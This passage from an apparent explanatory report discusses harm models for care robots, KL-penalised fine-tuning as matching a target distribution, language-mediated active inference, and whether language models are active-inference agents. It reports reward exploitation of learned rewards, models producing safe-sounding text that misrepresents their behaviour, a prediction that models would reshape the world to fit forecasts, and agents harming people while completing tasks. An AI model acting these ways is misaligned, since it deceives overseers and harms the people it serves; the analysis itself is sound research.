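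**As a precision.** Harm models make mistakes, so it seems sensible to give them less weight when they are unreliable. It is better to reduce the weight on the model's evidence than the penalty for harm. If doubt about the model halves the penalty for "hurt" from 6.8 to 3.4 and leaves the other penalties alone, lifting scores 0.105 and asking 0.180, so the robot chooses the lower score and lifts. It has become less careful because it is less sure what counts as harm. In the observation example, where the doubt applied to the evidence, a robot that knew its harm model was poor kept asking.

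This works only if the robot's confidence in the harm model is justified. Suppose the robot believes that the model has the good rates, 95% and 12%, when it has the poor ones. After each "clear", the robot thinks the risk is 0.3% and lifts, but the real risk is nine times higher. A designer could easily make this mistake by measuring reliability on familiar cases, as the drop from 86.2 to 65.7 in Jiao and Anderson's tests suggests. Chen and colleagues found that a detector moved to a new setting could still rank cases well even though its threshold was wrong, and that adjusting the threshold recovered much of the lost accuracy. Adjusting the care robot's threshold would require correctly labelled examples from the ward.

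### Fine-tuning towards a preferred distribution

Turning a cost into a probability distribution is less arbitrary than it may look, because a common way of training language models does something very similar. Developers fine-tune a model to earn a high reward, with a penalty for moving too far from how it wrote before. Korbak and colleagues show that this is equivalent to moving the model toward a target distribution.

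Let p₀(x) be the probability that the original model writes the text x, and p(x) the probability that the fine-tuned model does. Training maximises

J(p) = E_p[r(x)] − η KL[p ‖ p₀]

where r is the reward and η is the weight of the penalty. (Korbak and colleagues call it β.) Now define a target distribution that multiplies the original probability of each text by an exponential of its reward:

p\*(x) = p₀(x) exp(r(x)/η) / Z

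Taking logs and rearranging gives r(x) = η[ln p\*(x) − ln p₀(x) + ln Z]. Substituting this into J, and writing out the divergence as an average of ln p(x) − ln p₀(x), makes the p₀ terms cancel:

J(p) = η E_p[ln p\*(x) − ln p(x)] + η ln Z = −η KL[p ‖ p\*] + η ln Z

The last term doesn't depend on p, so maximising J is the same as minimising the divergence from p\*, which is zero only when the fine-tuned model matches the target exactly. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for an agent's whole sequence of steps.

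For example, a resident with a sore shoulder asks a robot to lift her. Before fine-tuning, the robot's language model agrees 60% of the time, asks about her shoulder 30% of the time and refuses 10% of the time. Suppose the learned costs are 2 for agreeing, 0 for asking and 1 for refusing, and the reward is minus the cost. With η = 1, the target is to agree 19% of the time, ask 72% and refuse 9%. With η = 0.5, the target is to agree 3% of the time, ask 92% and refuse 4%.

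KL[p ‖ p\*] has the same form as risk, with the model's output distribution as the forecast and p\* as the preference. If the original model gave every text the same probability, p\* would be exactly exp(−βc)/Z, with β = 1/η. Korbak and colleagues name active inference as one of the frameworks that describe behaviour this way. They see an advantage over maximising reward alone, which would make a model produce only its highest-scoring text.

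This doesn't make a fine-tuned language model an active-inference agent. An active-inference agent has preferences about its future observations or the future state of the world, while this target is about what the model writes. The objective also has no hidden states, no ambiguity term and no reward for gathering information. Even if x includes the results of the agent's actions, the agent may never reach the target, because it can choose only its own part of x. For example, it can ask more often, but it can't make a sore shoulder hurt less by preferring that.

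The proof also doesn't establish that the target is good. If the cost model rates sedating people as harmless, matching p\* perfectly means sedating people. The target also retains the original model's tendencies, which is why agreeing to the lift still had a probability of 19%. Korbak and colleagues see it as an advantage of their view that it distinguishes choosing the wrong target from failing to reach the right one.

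The penalty also does not prevent the model from exploiting errors. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports a finding that, at the same distance from the original model, an explicit penalty raised the score on the learned reward but not the true reward. It adds that in practice such penalties often make little difference compared with stopping training early.

### Preferences written in plain language

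*A Framework for Inherently Safer AGI through Language-Mediated Active Inference* (Bo Wen, 2025) proposes using a language model for the whole generative model. The A, B, C and D arrays become sentences. For example, B might state that a "rotate" operation turns a pattern 90 degrees clockwise. Beliefs and preferences stay in separate texts, so people can read and correct them.

Several agents would work in a hierarchy. Agents at the top would pass preferences down, starting from human values, and agents below would report prediction errors up. Each agent would rank its plans by expected free energy, but the language model would reason about the terms in words. It would check the result by reasoning from two equivalent forms of the equation until both led to the same conclusion.

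If a robot's preferences were written in plain language, a nurse could check whether they included "avoid water above 38°C while pregnant", which would be much harder with a large table of probabilities. The designer also wouldn't have to list every injury in advance, since a language model has already learned that hot tubs, scalding tea and loose rugs can hurt people.

However, the written preference may not determine what the agent does. The language model still has to weigh a 5% chance of injury against a delay, and the sentence "residents must not be hurt" doesn't specify how. The agents that booked the scan after noting the danger to a pacemaker patient had also put the relevant fact in readable text. Agreement between two forms of one equation isn't an independent check either, because the same language model interprets both and may overlook the same harm twice.

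Nobody has tested Wen's proposal, and Wen writes that the work "remains conceptual" and its predictions are hypothetical. Wen suggests trying it on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of visual puzzles about coloured grids, with added measures of how well the agent accepts correction, keeps its original preferences and explains itself. These measures are reasonable, but solving the puzzles can't harm anyone, so the tests wouldn't show whether the agent recognises harm. Wen also acknowledges that language may be less transparent than it looks, and criticises other approaches because a model can learn to produce "safe-sounding" text that doesn't match its behaviour, a criticism that seems to apply to this proposal too.

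### Are language models already active-inference agents?

Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov argue in *Predictive Minds* (2023) that language models fit active inference better than people assume. A language model has a generative model, and its training reduces its error in predicting text, which they compare to perception. Its outputs are actions, because people follow its advice, run its code and publish what it writes.

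The main difference they saw was in the feedback. In Filan's interview, Kulveit points out that if he moves his hand, what he sees changes immediately. A language model's words could affect the world, but in 2023 the effects mostly didn't return to its training, and developers trained a new model only about once a year. Kulveit and colleagues expected this gap to close in three ways, each faster than the last:

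- A model's published outputs become training data for its successor.
- Developers fine-tune later versions on conversations with users.
- The model learns continuously from its own outputs and people's responses.

They predicted that closing the gap would make models more aware of themselves. They compare a model to a person who sees only the feeds from dozens of security cameras, and who could wave a hand to find out which figure on the screens is them. More worryingly, they predicted that models would learn to change the world to fit their predictions, even if nobody tried to make them.

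Kulveit and colleagues also discuss other researchers' objection that living things learn by acting with a purpose, which gives them a sense that things matter. They think this difference may mostly disappear as the feedback gets faster. Kiefer would disagree, because he doubts that a digital computer can have motivations of its own.

The agents that Zhou and colleagues tested partly close this gap. They received a new screenshot at every step, for up to 40 steps, so they could see what a click had done before choosing the next one. But this is still what Kulveit and colleagues called a minimal version of the loop, in which a model responds to results within one task without learning from them permanently. It also doesn't confirm their prediction about changing the world to fit forecasts. The agents were following a user's instructions, the harm came from completing the task, and there was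 no sign that they were trying to make anything more predictable.

Faster feedback also won't teach an agent about harm unless the feedback includes the harm. After booking the hot tub, the agent sees a confirmation page and tells the colleague the job is done, but it never sees Mei at the spa. If its developers trained it on that episode by rewarding the completed booking, it would become more likely to make similar bookings, much as the robot that learned its preferences by counting came to prefer rough lifts.
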